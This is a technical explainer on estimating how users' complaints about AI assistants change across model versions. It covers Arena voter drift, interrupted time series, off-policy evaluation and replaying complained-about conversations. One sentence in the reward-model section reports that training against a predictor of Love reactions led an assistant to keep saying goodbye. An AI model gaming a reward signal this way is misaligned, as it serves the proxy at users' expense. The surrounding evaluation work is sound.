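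Returning voters also became harsher over time. Among 24,508 voter identifiers seen over at least a month, the "both are bad" share rose by 1.90 points a month within the same identifier. When the same identifier judged the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month, though this estimate uses only 11,642 votes and has a standard error of 0.68. Voters who arrived later were also harsher on their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points per month, which suggests that they had formed their standards elsewhere.

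Seeing a strong model in one comparison did not make a voter harsher in the next. This is mildly reassuring for companies that worry a new version will lower users' opinion of the reference, although weeks of exposure could have a different effect.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu then tested whether frozen models can correct for the drift. For each of eighteen frequently judged models, they estimated the monthly shift from pairs that did not include that model, and subtracted it from the verdicts on the model's own pairs. Because the models had not changed, a perfect correction would leave no trend. The correction reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

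That supports the common-shift assumption well, at least on average. Still, four of the eighteen models had a statistically significant trend, three upwards and one downwards, whereas chance alone would produce about one. So a company would be safer using several reference models than one.

### Prompts, serving and interface

Something other than voters' rising standards could explain the trend. For instance, voters may have begun to ask harder questions, which even unchanged models would answer less well. When Chen, Zheng and Zhu controlled for the prompt's language, length, difficulty tags and other features, the trend was still 1.57 points a month. It was 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts with a single exchange.

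They also calculated that, under a common rule of thumb, unrecorded features of the prompts would have to matter 36 times as much as the recorded ones to eliminate the trend. That figure is less conclusive than it sounds, because the recorded features explain only about 2% of the variation in votes on a given pair, and the rule of thumb assumes that a complete description of the prompts would explain little more. If a complete description could explain 10%, and the unrecorded features mattered as much as the recorded ones, the trend would fall to 0.98. It would vanish only if prompts could explain 23%.

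A vendor can also change how it serves a fixed version, for example by altering the hidden instructions or limiting the length of answers. The log records the length of answers but not their text. Only eight of the 40 models checked passed a strict test for stable length. On pairs of those models, the "both are bad" share still rose by 1.16 points a month. It rose by 1.41 on pairs of dated OpenAI and Anthropic models and by 2.12 on pairs of open-weight models. The length test would not detect a change that made answers worse without changing their length, but to explain the rise, such a change would have to affect many unrelated models at about the same time.

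The site's developers also changed its interface, editing the code of the voting page 56 times, including eleven major edits. The trend was 2.61 points a month within the periods between major edits, and 1.03 within the much shorter periods between all edits. Verdicts jumped by an average of 1.6 points, up or down, at the major edits, but they jumped by the same amount at 36 placebo dates without a major edit. The direction of the trend still seems reliable, but its speed is uncertain by a factor of two or more.

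On 7 August 2024, a new top-rated model arrived on the site and daily votes rose from about 5,800 to 7,500. The "both are bad" share on unchanged pairs rose by 8.7 points. It is hard to tell whether the new model raised people's standards or different people were voting. Leaving out that week reduces the overall trend only slightly, to 1.56.

### How far the Arena result carries over

Arena's voters are people who enjoy comparing AI models, and they may raise their standards faster than ordinary users. Voter identifiers come from network addresses, so several people in an office can look like one voter. Some of the change within identifiers could therefore come from different people using the same connection. Without the prompt text, nobody can compare verdicts on identical requests. The data end in August 2024, so they can't show whether standards have kept rising at the same pace since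 then.

The votes also can't show whether users have raised their standards or are checking answers more closely. A voter who used to accept a plausible answer may now want a better one, or may have started checking and noticed mistakes that were always there. Both are changes in the user, so comparing against a frozen reference removes their effect. But they call for different responses, because closer checking means the earlier approval was partly undeserved. Chen, Zheng and Zhu suggest using answers with known flaws to test which change has occurred.

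A "both are bad" vote is also easier to give than a complaint, since everyone who votes has to press one of four buttons. An increase of 1.71 points on an average of 17.1% is a relative increase of a tenth. There is no evidence yet that complaints grow in the same proportion, but if they did, a rate of 2.0% would become 2.2% in a month. In the March and April example, that would double version B's estimated advantage on the same tasks from 0.2 to 0.4 points.

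Stricter users can also hide real progress. "Both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes on the site in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, even though an average model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. A company's assistant may have improved a great deal even if its complaint rate stays flat for a year.

### Interrupted time series

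A company that kept no reference model can still use its history of complaints. The simplest approach is to compare each version with the one before. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (Munira and Manikonda, 2026) does this with 210,840 reviews of the chatbot app Character AI, subtracting each version's average rating from the next version's. This difference includes any trend already under way.

An interrupted time series estimates that trend first and then measures how far complaints depart from it. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, explain the method, and their 2020 corrigendum gives the correct equation:

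$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T + \beta_2 X_t + \beta_3 (T - T_0) X_t$$

$Y_t$ is the complaint rate at time $T$, and $X_t$ is 0 before the release at time $T_0$ and 1 afterwards. $\beta_1$ is the trend before the release, $\beta_2$ is the jump at the release, and $\beta_3$ is the change in slope after it.

Suppose complaints start at 2.0% and rise by 0.02 points a week. On that trend, they would reach 2.4% by week 20. The company releases a new version that week, complaints jump to 2.7%, and they then rise by 0.05 points a week. The jump is 0.3 points, and the change in slope is 0.03 points a week. The equation in the original tutorial had $T$ in place of $(T - T_0)$. With the same data, it gives $\beta_2 = -0.3$, so anyone who read $\beta_2$ as the jump would report a fall in complaints.

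Different events should leave different patterns in user feedback. An outage should cause a brief spike in complaints at a time recorded in the server logs. A price rise may increase complaints for months, but only among paying users, so free users can serve as a comparison group. Publicity brings in new users, but researchers can exclude them by plotting only accounts that existed beforehand. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise choosing the expected pattern before looking at the outcome, because a researcher who tries several will often find one that fits by chance. They also recommend adjusting for seasonal patterns, which for an assistant would include school terms and holidays.

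For example, Italy banned smoking in public places in January 2005, and hospital admissions for acute coronary events then fell by about 11%. Adjusting for the seasons hardly changed this estimate. But Italian hospitals had also been introducing a new diagnostic test since 2000, and the basic statistical model can't separate the test's effect from the ban's.

The same problem arises with AI releases. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) uses an interrupted time series to study a Reddit community for people with AI partners before and after the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The method can distinguish an immediate change in sentiment from a gradual one, but it can't distinguish dislike of GPT-5 from grief over the loss of GPT-4o.

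Staggering a release helps distinguish the effects of a changed model from those of outside events. If the company releases the new version in Canada one week and in Germany the next, and complaints jump in each country on its own release date, a rival's worldwide launch is an unlikely explanation. If complaints fall again after the company withdraws the version, that is further evidence that the version caused them.

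### Complaints about features the release did not touch

Suppose the release changed the model that writes answers but not voice dictation. If complaints about dictation also rise, something besides the new model is probably raising complaints. Dictation complaints are a negative control, an outcome that the release can't affect but that the other influences on complaints can.

*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) explains that both conditions matter. If the new model misunderstands dictated requests and people blame the dictation, the release affects the control. If dictation runs on its own servers, the outage doesn't affect it, so it can't show the outage's effect. It may still show the effect of a price rise, which could make paying users less patient with every feature.

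The control can show no change even when expectations or outside events have affected feedback. If users file 40 dictation complaints in one month, a real increase of 25% would add only 10, and chance often produces a difference that large. Two influences can also cancel out. For example, publicity might bring in newcomers who struggle with dictation but don't know how to report a problem. Bots and colleagues therefore advise deciding beforehand what will count as no change. They cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, only 4.3% of which explained why the control should share the bias it was meant to detect.

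A change in the control doesn't identify its cause either. *Negative controls* (Penning de Vries and Groenwold, 2023) points out that measurement error can also cause such a change. For example, a complaint detector introduced in the week of the release could have this effect.

Using the control to correct the complaint rate requires a much stronger assumption than using it to detect a problem. If dictation complaints rose by a quarter, the company could conclude that the release week's other events also raised complaints about answers by a quarter, from 2.0% to 2.5%, only if those events had the same proportional effect on both kinds of complaint. A frozen reference model makes a more believable correction because it does the same job as the product.

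### The dispute over ChatGPT in 2023

In the summer of 2023, many users were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse. OpenAI denied degrading the model. Willison (2023), a software developer, thought it more likely that people were noticing its flaws now that the novelty had worn off, though he also complained that OpenAI published no proper release notes.

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) tested for changes in the models themselves by giving the same tasks to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the revised version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The prompt included an instruction to think step by step. The March version of GPT-4 followed it, but the June version usually just answered yes or no, and the average length of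 GPT-4's answers fell from 638 characters to four.

The first version of the paper tested only prime numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tried 500 composite numbers in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They concluded that neither version could do the task. They also objected to the coding test, which failed the June version for adding text around its code and did not check whether the code itself was correct. They argued more generally that a model's behaviour can change while its capabilities stay the same, because companies regularly adjust how a model responds but rarely repeat the training that gives it its abilities.

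The revised test added 500 composite numbers, drawn at random from between 1,000 and 20,000. About two thirds of the composite numbers in that range are even or end in 5, so a program that called those composite and everything else prime would score about 84%, far better than guessing. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with small factors to rule out this shortcut. The March version's score of 84% is therefore compatible with their view that it couldn't test primes properly, although it doesn't prove that the model used the shortcut.

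Even so, the June version could have caused complaints. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a change in behaviour can hurt users as much as a loss of capability, because prompts that used to work may stop working. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says that an application can start misbehaving when the model underneath it changes without notice. A user whose prompt stopped working in June had a complaint they wouldn't have had with the March version, even if a different prompt would have worked on the new model.

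The 2023 study shows that the system changed, but it didn't measure complaints, so it can't show how many of them the change caused. Arena's voters also became harsher towards unchanged models that year. On the same pairs, the share of "both are bad" votes was 6.5 points higher in December than in May. Both explanations for the complaints may have been partly right. Investigations at Anthropic and OpenAI later found that other waves of complaints did involve real defects.

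A company can monitor its own model for such changes by repeating a fixed set of questions. *ChatLog* (2023) recorded ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks every month, and to some of those questions every day. Fixed questions with automatic scoring can reveal a change in the model even while users' standards are changing, but they will miss a change that affects only kinds of requests they don't cover.

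## Estimating another model's complaint rate from logged feedback

A company that kept no reference model may still have useful records, because many assistants run several models at once. A program called a router reads each request and chooses which model answers it. If the router chooses partly at random, its log resembles an experiment in which some models are more likely than others to receive a given request. The company can then estimate how many complaints each model would draw if it answered every request. This method, called off-policy evaluation, uses data logged under one policy, or rule for choosing responses, to estimate how another policy would have performed.

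For each conversation $i$, the log needs the request $x_i$, the model $a_i$ that answered it, the assignment probability $p_i$ (the chance that the router would send that request to that model), and the feedback $y_i$, which is 1 if the user complained and 0 if not. In a new invented example, a router chooses between models A and B.

| Requests (invented figures) | Sent to A | Complaints | Rate | Sent to B | Complaints | Rate |
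|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 800 | 40 | 5.0% |
| Easy | 800 | 8 | 1.0% | 200 | 2 | 1.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 20 | 2.0% | 1,000 | 42 | 4.2% |

A drew more complaints than B on hard requests, but it looks more than twice as good in the totals because it got most of the easy requests.

### Inverse probability weighting

A hard request had a one in five chance of going to A, so each hard request that A answered has to stand in for five. A's 12 complaints on hard requests therefore count as 60. Easy requests went to A with probability 0.8, so its 8 complaints there count as 10. That makes 70 complaints in 2,000 requests, or 3.5%. The same calculation for B gives $40/0.8 + 2/0.2 = 60$ complaints, or 3.0%. In general,

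$$\hat r_A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,a_i = A} \frac{y_i}{p_i}$$

where $n$ counts all the requests, including those that went to B. The estimate is right on average because a request reaches A with probability $p_i$ and then counts $1/p_i$ times, and the two cancel. Horvitz and Thompson introduced the idea in 1952 for surveys that sample some people more often than others. A randomised comparison with equal arms is the special case in which every $p_i$ is one half.

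Here weighting gives the same answer as direct standardisation to an even mix of hard and easy requests. Weighting is more useful when the router uses a score with hundreds of possible values, because the analyst needs only the routing probability and doesn't have to sort requests into categories.

The company can also evaluate a different router. If the new router would pick the logged model with probability $\pi(a_i \mid x_i)$, the weight becomes $\pi(a_i \mid x_i)/p_i$. Sending every hard request to B and every easy one to A gives $40/0.8 + 8/0.8 = 60$ complaints, the same as using B for everything. If A is cheaper to run, the company could save money without drawing more complaints.

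The log contains too little data to establish a difference between A and B. Even if the conversations are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1.5 to 2.5 percentage points. The log would need about 33,000 requests for a difference of 0.5 points to be statistically significant.

### Self-normalised and doubly robust estimates

Weighting can produce impossible answers. Suppose the router happens to send A 220 hard requests instead of 200, along with 800 easy ones, and every single user complains. The estimate is $(220/0.2 + 800/0.8)/2{,}000$, a complaint rate of 105%. The self-normalised estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of requests:

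$$\hat r_A^{\text{SN}} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,a_i=A} y_i/p_i}{\sum_{i:\,a_i=A} 1/p_i}$$

The numerator and denominator are now both 2,100, so the rate is 100%. In the original example, A's weights already add up to 2,000, so its estimate stays at 3.5%. The usual references are Hájek (1964) and Swaminathan and Joachims (2015). The estimator is slightly biased in small samples, but this is normally acceptable because its results are steadier.

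Another approach is to skip the weights and train a program to predict the chance of a complaint. The analyst averages its predictions $\hat m_A(x_i)$ for model A over all the requests. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, call this the direct method, and point out that it can be badly biased if the predictions are wrong. They combine it with weighting, using a formula that Cassel and colleagues had suggested for regression in 1976:

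$$\hat r_A^{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat m_A(x_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,a_i=A}\frac{y_i - \hat m_A(x_i)}{p_i}$$

The first term is the average prediction, and the second corrects it using A's conversations. Suppose the program correctly predicts a 1% complaint rate on easy requests but predicts 4% on hard ones, where the true rate is 6%. The average prediction is 2.5%. A drew 12 complaints on its 200 hard requests instead of the predicted 8. Each of the four extra complaints is weighted by five, so together they count as 20, which adds one percentage point and gives the correct rate of 3.5%.

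The estimator is called doubly robust because it works if either the predictions or the probabilities are right. The table shows what happens if the analyst believes hard requests had a 50% chance of going to A when the true chance was 20%.

| Estimate of A's complaint rate (invented figures, true rate 3.5%) | Correct probabilities | Wrong probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting alone | 3.5% | 1.7% |
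| Predictions alone, 4% for hard requests | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Doubly robust, 4% for hard requests | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| Doubly robust, 6% for hard requests | 3.5% | 3.5% |

Dudík and colleagues prove that when both the predictions and the probabilities are wrong, the bias is the average, over requests, of the product of the two errors. On hard requests, the prediction is 2 points too low and the error in the probability is $1 - 0.2/0.5 = 0.6$, so the product is 1.2 points. Hard requests are half the total, so the estimate is 0.6 points too low.

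The researchers tested the estimators on nine public classification datasets. For each example, they revealed whether one randomly chosen label was correct and hid the rest, and they repeated this 500 times. Weighting and the doubly robust estimator were both unbiased, while the direct method had a much larger bias. The doubly robust estimates also varied less than those from weighting alone. The test favoured weighting because the researchers had set the probability of choosing each label themselves.

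The gain in precision is likely to be small for complaints, which are rare and hard to predict. In the router example, even knowing A's two complaint rates exactly would reduce the standard error only from 0.88 points to 0.86.

### What the log has to contain

The router also has to give each model some chance of answering every kind of request, a condition statisticians call overlap, or support. Suppose it had sent all the hard requests to B. A's true rate would still be 3.5%, but the weighted estimate would be 0.5% and the self-normalised one 1.0%, because neither formula accounts for the missing hard requests. The analyst would see no sign of the error in the calculation.

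Many routers follow fixed rules, so a request sent to one model has no chance of reaching the other. The company can fix this by sending a small random share of requests to the other model. A very small share gives noisy results, because a request with a 1% chance of reaching model A counts 100 times if it does.

A new model violates the condition for every request. If model C has never answered anyone, its assignment probability is always zero and the log contains no conversations to weight. The doubly robust formula still produces a number, but its correction term is empty, so the estimate is only the prediction of a program fitted without any user reactions to C.

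The remaining condition is that the router's choices don't depend on anything that affects complaints but is missing from the log. Suppose A and B are equally good, and half of the 1,000 hard requests come from irritated users, who complain 8% of the time, while the others complain 4% of the time. The router detects irritation and sends B 95% of the irritated users' requests and 65% of the rest. If the log records only the difficulty of each request, B appears worse than A, with complaints on 6.4% of its hard requests compared with 4.5% for A.

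This is easy to prevent if the router saves the probabilities it used. Weighting A's irritated users by 1/0.05 and the rest by 1/0.35 gives an estimated complaint rate of 6%, and the equivalent calculation for B also gives 6%, even though the log doesn't record users' moods. If users pick the model from a menu instead, nobody knows the probabilities, and the analyst has to assume that the recorded traits explain the choice.

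Even a perfect log shows only how many complaints each model would have drawn from those users at that time.

### Why weighting whole answers fails

There seems to be a way to evaluate a new model after all. The new model could in principle have written some of the answers in the log, so the analyst could treat each text as the choice and weight it by how much more likely the new model is to write it. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The weight is therefore also a product:

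$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\text{probability of token } t \text{ under the new model}}{\text{probability of token } t \text{ under the old model}}$$

Small differences between the models add up over hundreds of tokens. The damage shows in the effective sample size, which estimates how many equally weighted conversations would carry as much information:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

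In the router example, A's weights are 5 for 200 conversations and 1.25 for 800. The effective sample size is $2{,}000^2/6{,}250 = 640$, so the uneven routing loses about a third of the information.

For texts, suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, which means the new model typically makes each token about 10% more or less likely. Over 500 tokens, the variance of the total is $500 \times 0.1^2 = 5$. The total is roughly normal, and for weights of this kind the effective share of the sample is

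$$\frac{\text{ESS}}{n} \approx \frac{E[w]^2}{E[w^2]} = e^{-5} \approx 0.0067$$

A log of 10,000 conversations then carries as much information as about 67. With answers of 100 tokens the figure would be about 3,700, and with 1,000 tokens it would be less than one. The effective sample size that an analyst calculates from the log will often be too high, because the log may not yet contain the rare, very large weights that lower it most.

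Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tried this kind of weighting on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. They compared five versions of an assistant, including one that was deliberately unhelpful, and used GPT-5's verdicts as the truth. The effective sample size fell below 1% of the log. Self-normalised weighting ranked pairs of versions correctly 38% of the time, less than the 50% expected from random guessing.

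Some of the trouble came from the probabilities. One version was a clone of the model that produced the log, so every weight should have been 1 and the effective sample size should have been 100%, but it was 26%. A company that gets its model from an outside supplier may not be able to get these probabilities.

The team then smoothed the weights, which raised the effective sample size above 80%, but the rankings were still right only 47% of the time. Landesberg and Narayan explain that, for versions that differed meaningfully from the original, only 19% to 49% of the logged answers were the sort of text that makes up 90% of the new version's output. Smoothing the weights can't supply the missing answers, so a high effective sample size doesn't guarantee a good estimate.

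Repeated estimates can also agree closely and still be wrong. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) reports a simulation in which the old and new models' answers were made progressively less alike. In the most extreme case, the true value was about 11.45, but almost every weight was close to zero, so the weighted estimate was also close to zero in practically all 200 repetitions.

In an earlier study, *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (2024), Bhargava, Jain and colleagues avoided long products by limiting the possible answers to seven ready-made responses for each of 500 prompts. They calculated how likely two small models, Phi-3 and Llama 3, were to produce each response relative to the other six. They treated Phi-3 as the logged model and Llama 3 as the new one, and estimated how often a model's first choice would match people's favourite from a short list.

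Ordinary weighting gave the largest errors at every list length. Weighting by the set of responses on the list, regardless of their order, gave the smallest errors for lists of more than two. This makes sense because a set is more likely to appear than any one ordering of it, so the weights are less extreme. But a real assistant has many more than seven possible answers, and the method becomes harder to apply as that number grows.

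### Weighting the choice of model or prompt

A company can avoid the problem by weighting the decision that led to the text. Let $q(s \mid x, a)$ be the chance that model $a$ writes text $s$ in reply to request $x$. If only the router changes, this factor is the same before and after:

$$\frac{\pi(a \mid x)\, q(s \mid x, a)}{p(a \mid x)\, q(s \mid x, a)} = \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{p(a \mid x)}$$

The length of the answer no longer matters. The same cancellation applies when choosing between prompts or deciding whether to let the model search the web, as long as the log includes every option.

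Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, applied this to a health coach that could search the web, run code or send an email. Seven students used it and rated 280 of its 350 answers from one to five stars. For each answer, the coach chose which tool to use, if any, and whether to be concise or detailed.

The log didn't contain the assignment probabilities, so the researchers estimated them. They trained classifiers to predict each choice from features of the conversation and the user, then multiplied the two probabilities. If the coach had a 50% chance of searching and a 25% chance of giving a detailed answer, an answer where it did both gets a weight of 1/(0.5 × 0.25) = 8 when evaluating a rule that always does both. They capped the weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them.

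The students hadn't rated every answer, so the team also estimated the chance of a rating, much like the reporting probability for complaints. Their estimate of satisfaction is doubly robust:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\hat q(x_t,\pi) + \frac{m_t}{\hat p_{\text{rate},t}}\, w_t\,\big[r_t - \hat q(x_t,a_t)\big]\right)$$

Here $\hat q$ is the predicted rating, $r_t$ is the actual rating, $w_t$ is the weight for the coach's choices, and $m_t$ is 1 if the student rated the answer and 0 if not. Dividing by $\hat p_{\text{rate},t}$, the estimated chance of a rating, corrects for situations in which students seldom rated answers, but not for cases where satisfaction itself affects whether a student gives a rating.

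The study compared four rules for using tools. The objective score rewards working tools and qualities such as speed and clarity. Satisfaction is measured relative to the average rating. The combined score weights these components differently for students with high and low health literacy.

| Rule | Objective score | Satisfaction | Combined score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use a tool | 0.328 | −0.623 | 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198) |
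| Always use a tool | 0.229 | −0.654 | 0.304 (0.001 to 0.524) |
| Simple rules | 0.309 | −0.625 | 0.006 (−0.111 to 0.174) |
| Rules adjusted for health literacy | 0.253 | −0.656 | 0.113 (−0.016 to 0.284) |

Always using a tool gets the highest combined score but does worse than never using one on both of the other measures. Ozolcer and Bae note that the columns use different scales and estimators and aren't additive. Still, which approach ranks first depends on how the researchers combined the measures. The objective score of 0.229 is also hard to reconcile with the log, where about four in five tool calls succeeded. At +1 for a success and −1 for a failure, that success rate would average roughly +0.6.

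The reconstructed probabilities are also unreliable. For the choice of tool, they differed from the actual frequencies by about 16 percentage points on average. If the true chance is 20% and the classifier estimates 36%, a weight that should be 5 becomes 2.8. The classifiers also used only summary features, so if the coach tended to use tools when a question was awkward in a way those features didn't record, the estimates would be biased.

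The paper's main warning is that always using a tool would harm some people, especially those with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. That group's estimated satisfaction was 1.4 standard deviations lower than with no tools. But the study divides seven people into four groups, so this could reflect the tastes of one or two students. The estimates also treat each answer separately, ignoring any effect a tool has on the rest of the conversation. The study demonstrates the procedure well, but its evidence is too weak to justify changing a health coach.

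### Using similarity between texts

Weighting the choice of prompt gives noisy estimates when there are many prompts. With 1,000 equally likely prompts and 50,000 logged conversations, each prompt gets about 50 conversations and, at a 2% complaint rate, about one complaint. But different prompts often lead to nearly the same text, so the company can learn something about one prompt from feedback on another.

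Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, use this to learn which prompt suits which user. They turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. They then base the weight on how often the old and new rules each produce a text in the logged text's neighbourhood. Widening the neighbourhood makes the weights less extreme but mixes in more texts that users might react to differently.

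In a simulation with 1,000 options, the new method did better with 500 logged examples than the alternatives did with 8,000. A more realistic test used MovieLens, a collection of ten million film ratings. A language model wrote film descriptions using one of 1,000 prompts, each a word connected with films, genres or culture. The log had 50,000 entries. Over 25 trials, the new method improved on descriptions written without a prompt about five times as much as the other methods did on average.

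The reactions to these descriptions, however, came from a program trained on the ratings and on machine-written film descriptions, not from users. The program may well respond more smoothly to small changes in wording than a person would. The fivefold figure is also a ratio of improvements, so it could be large partly because the other methods improved very little.

Xiang and colleagues extend the idea to a new model. Their method, OTROPE, needs some of the old model's answers with human verdicts, and a set of the new model's answers without them. Several small language models predict the human verdict on every answer. The estimate is

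$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat g(\tilde z_j) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big[g(z_i) - \hat g(z_i)\big]$$

where $\tilde z_j$ are the new model's answers, $z_i$ are the old model's, $g$ is the human verdict and $\hat g$ is the prediction. The structure is the same as in the doubly robust formula, but the weights come from optimal transport, a technique for finding the cheapest way to move one pile of earth into the shape of another. An old answer gets a large weight if many of the new model's answers lie close to it. Nobody has to calculate the probability of a text.

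One test used human votes from Chatbot Arena. The task was to estimate how often people would prefer GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo to a set of weaker models, using labelled answers from Koala-13B, an early open model. The true rates were 75.5% for GPT-4 and 60.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table gives the average error when a small trained network combined the judges' predictions.

| Method | GPT-4, error in points | GPT-3.5 Turbo, error in points |
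|---|---|---|
| Weighting alone | 41.4 | 27.2 |
| Doubly robust | 8.8 | 6.5 |
| Predictions with an unweighted correction | 8.6 | 7.5 |
| OTROPE | 4.9 | 1.0 |

The first two rows may understate how well the older methods can perform, because token probabilities were unavailable and a classifier had to estimate the weights. OTROPE's advantage is also less secure than the table suggests. Its results used embeddings compressed to 128 numbers each. With 64 numbers, the error for GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 1.0 to 7.6 points, only slightly below the unweighted correction's 8.0 points.

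OTROPE still needs the new model's answers to overlap with the labelled ones, but in meaning rather than exact wording. Xiang and colleagues checked this by measuring the distance from each of the new model's answers to the nearest labelled answer, relative to its distance from the new model's nearest other answer. The typical ratio was about 1 on Chatbot Arena. On a second dataset, RewardBench 2, it was almost 6, and the error for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 10.3 points. OTROPE still beat the alternatives there, but an error that size would hide any difference in complaint rates discussed so far.

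Both methods work best if users react similarly to similar texts. But a correct tax calculation and a wrong one may differ by a single digit, so their embeddings would be nearly identical even if one user is content and the other clicks thumbs-down. Similarity is probably more reliable for complaints about tone or length than for those about errors.

### Relying on a reward model

If a company can run the new model on old requests, it can score the new answers with a program instead of using weights. Such a program, often called a reward model, could for example predict the chance of a complaint. In Landesberg and Narayan's comparison, this method ranked pairs of versions correctly 94% of the time on average. Adding a weighted correction from the log didn't improve the rankings, because the weights added mostly noise.

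To calibrate the scores, the researchers had a cheap language model score every answer and GPT-5 judge a small share of them, then fitted a curve to convert the cheap model's scores into GPT-5's. Without calibration, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in none of 50 repetitions, but they contained it about 95% of the time once the scores were calibrated and the intervals allowed for uncertainty in the curve.

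A curve fitted to one model's answers can be wrong for another's. The curve worked for a clone, a more expensive model and a version with a different prompt, but it overrated the deliberately unhelpful version by 0.31. A reward model trained on complaints about the old model could miss a fault that only the new one has. It can also reward the wrong behavior. For example, training with Meta's predictor of Love reactions made the assistant keep saying goodbye.

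Landesberg and Narayan therefore recommend checking a small sample of each new version's answers against the trusted measure, and not reporting an absolute score if the average error differs from zero. Their trusted measure was GPT-5, which can judge any answer on request. For complaints, the trusted measure is a real user's reaction, so the company has to let the new model answer some users. If it picks those conversations at random and records the probability of picking them, the log will also contain entries from the new model that ordinary weighting can use.

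## Replaying complained-about conversations on other models

A company can test a model that has never answered anyone by giving it the conversations users complained about and seeing whether it does better. Weighting old answers reveals little about such a model. Replaying conversations needs no live users, so engineers can do it before a release, but someone other than the user has to judge the new answers.

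### The procedure

Investigators start with a random sample of complaints about one version, because the complaints that staff remember are usually unrepresentative. For each complaint, they find the answer the user objected to, which isn't always the latest one. A user who writes "none of these totals match" in her eighth message may mean a table in the assistant's second answer. The investigators then cut the conversation so that it ends with the user's message just before the disputed answer.

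They then restore what the original model had at the time, including the hidden instructions, settings, uploaded files, tool results and date. Giving both models the same instructions and tools isolates the model's effect, but a new model may do badly with instructions written for its predecessor. It is often fairer to compare whole systems, with each model using its own instructions.

Each model answers every request several times, because answers vary by chance. Judges read the answers in shuffled order without knowing which model wrote them. They should see the complaint and decide whether each new answer avoids the original problem and whether it is acceptable overall.

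These two questions can have different answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, repeated the flagged error significantly less often than GPT-5.5 but made only slightly fewer factual errors overall.

### Replaying the original model

In a hypothetical set of 200 complaints, the alternative model gives a good answer to 60, or 30%. The investigators also rerun the original model, which gives a good answer to 30, or 15%. The unchanged original does better the second time because the investigators picked cases in which it had failed, and some of those failures were bad luck. Half of the alternative's apparent gain is therefore chance, and users could have got it by asking the original model again.

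For example, 160 of the complaints might concern requests that the original always gets wrong, and 40 might concern requests that it gets wrong one time in four. On replay, it would succeed on about 30 of those 40. In general, if the original fails on a request with probability $f$, and every failure is equally likely to draw a complaint, its expected success rate on replayed complaints is

$$1 - \frac{E[f^2]}{E[f]}$$

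where the averages cover all requests, including those that drew no complaint.

If the investigators take one answer from each model, the 200 cases might look like this:

| Invented figures | Original succeeds | Original fails |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative succeeds | 15 | 45 |
| Alternative fails | 15 | 125 |

Only the 60 cases in which one model succeeds and the other fails affect the comparison. With $b = 45$, $c = 15$ and $n = 200$, the difference and its standard error are

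$$\frac{b-c}{n} = 15\%, \qquad SE = \frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n} \approx 3.7\%$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 to 22 percentage points. Taking five answers per request would narrow it somewhat. The answers would still come from only 200 requests, so the analyst should average each model's results within a request before comparing the models.

### Conversations that drew no complaint

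Rerunning the original model on these conversations removes luck from the comparison, but the sample is still biased against that model. Suppose the original, version B, always fails at charts, version A always fails at tables, and users request both equally often. All the complaints about version B concern charts, so in a replay version A would succeed every time and version B would fail every time. But switching to version A would replace complaints about charts with complaints about tables.

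The investigators therefore need to replay conversations without complaints on both models too. If complaints make up a share $s$ of conversations, the change in the overall failure rate is

$$\Delta = s\,\Delta_{\text{complaints}} + (1-s)\,\Delta_{\text{others}}$$

With a complaint rate of 2%, the alternative's 15-point advantage on complained-about conversations lowers the overall failure rate by only 0.3 points. A failure rate 0.31 points higher in the other 98% of conversations would cancel out that gain.

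A rise that small is hard to detect. Many failures go unreported, so suppose the original model fails in 5% of the conversations without complaints. The usual sample-size formula then requires roughly 80,000 conversations for each model. Fewer are needed if the models tend to fail on the same requests, but still too many for people to read. A program would have to do most of the judging, and its errors would need correcting. A sample of about 450 could still detect a larger rise, from 5% to 10%.

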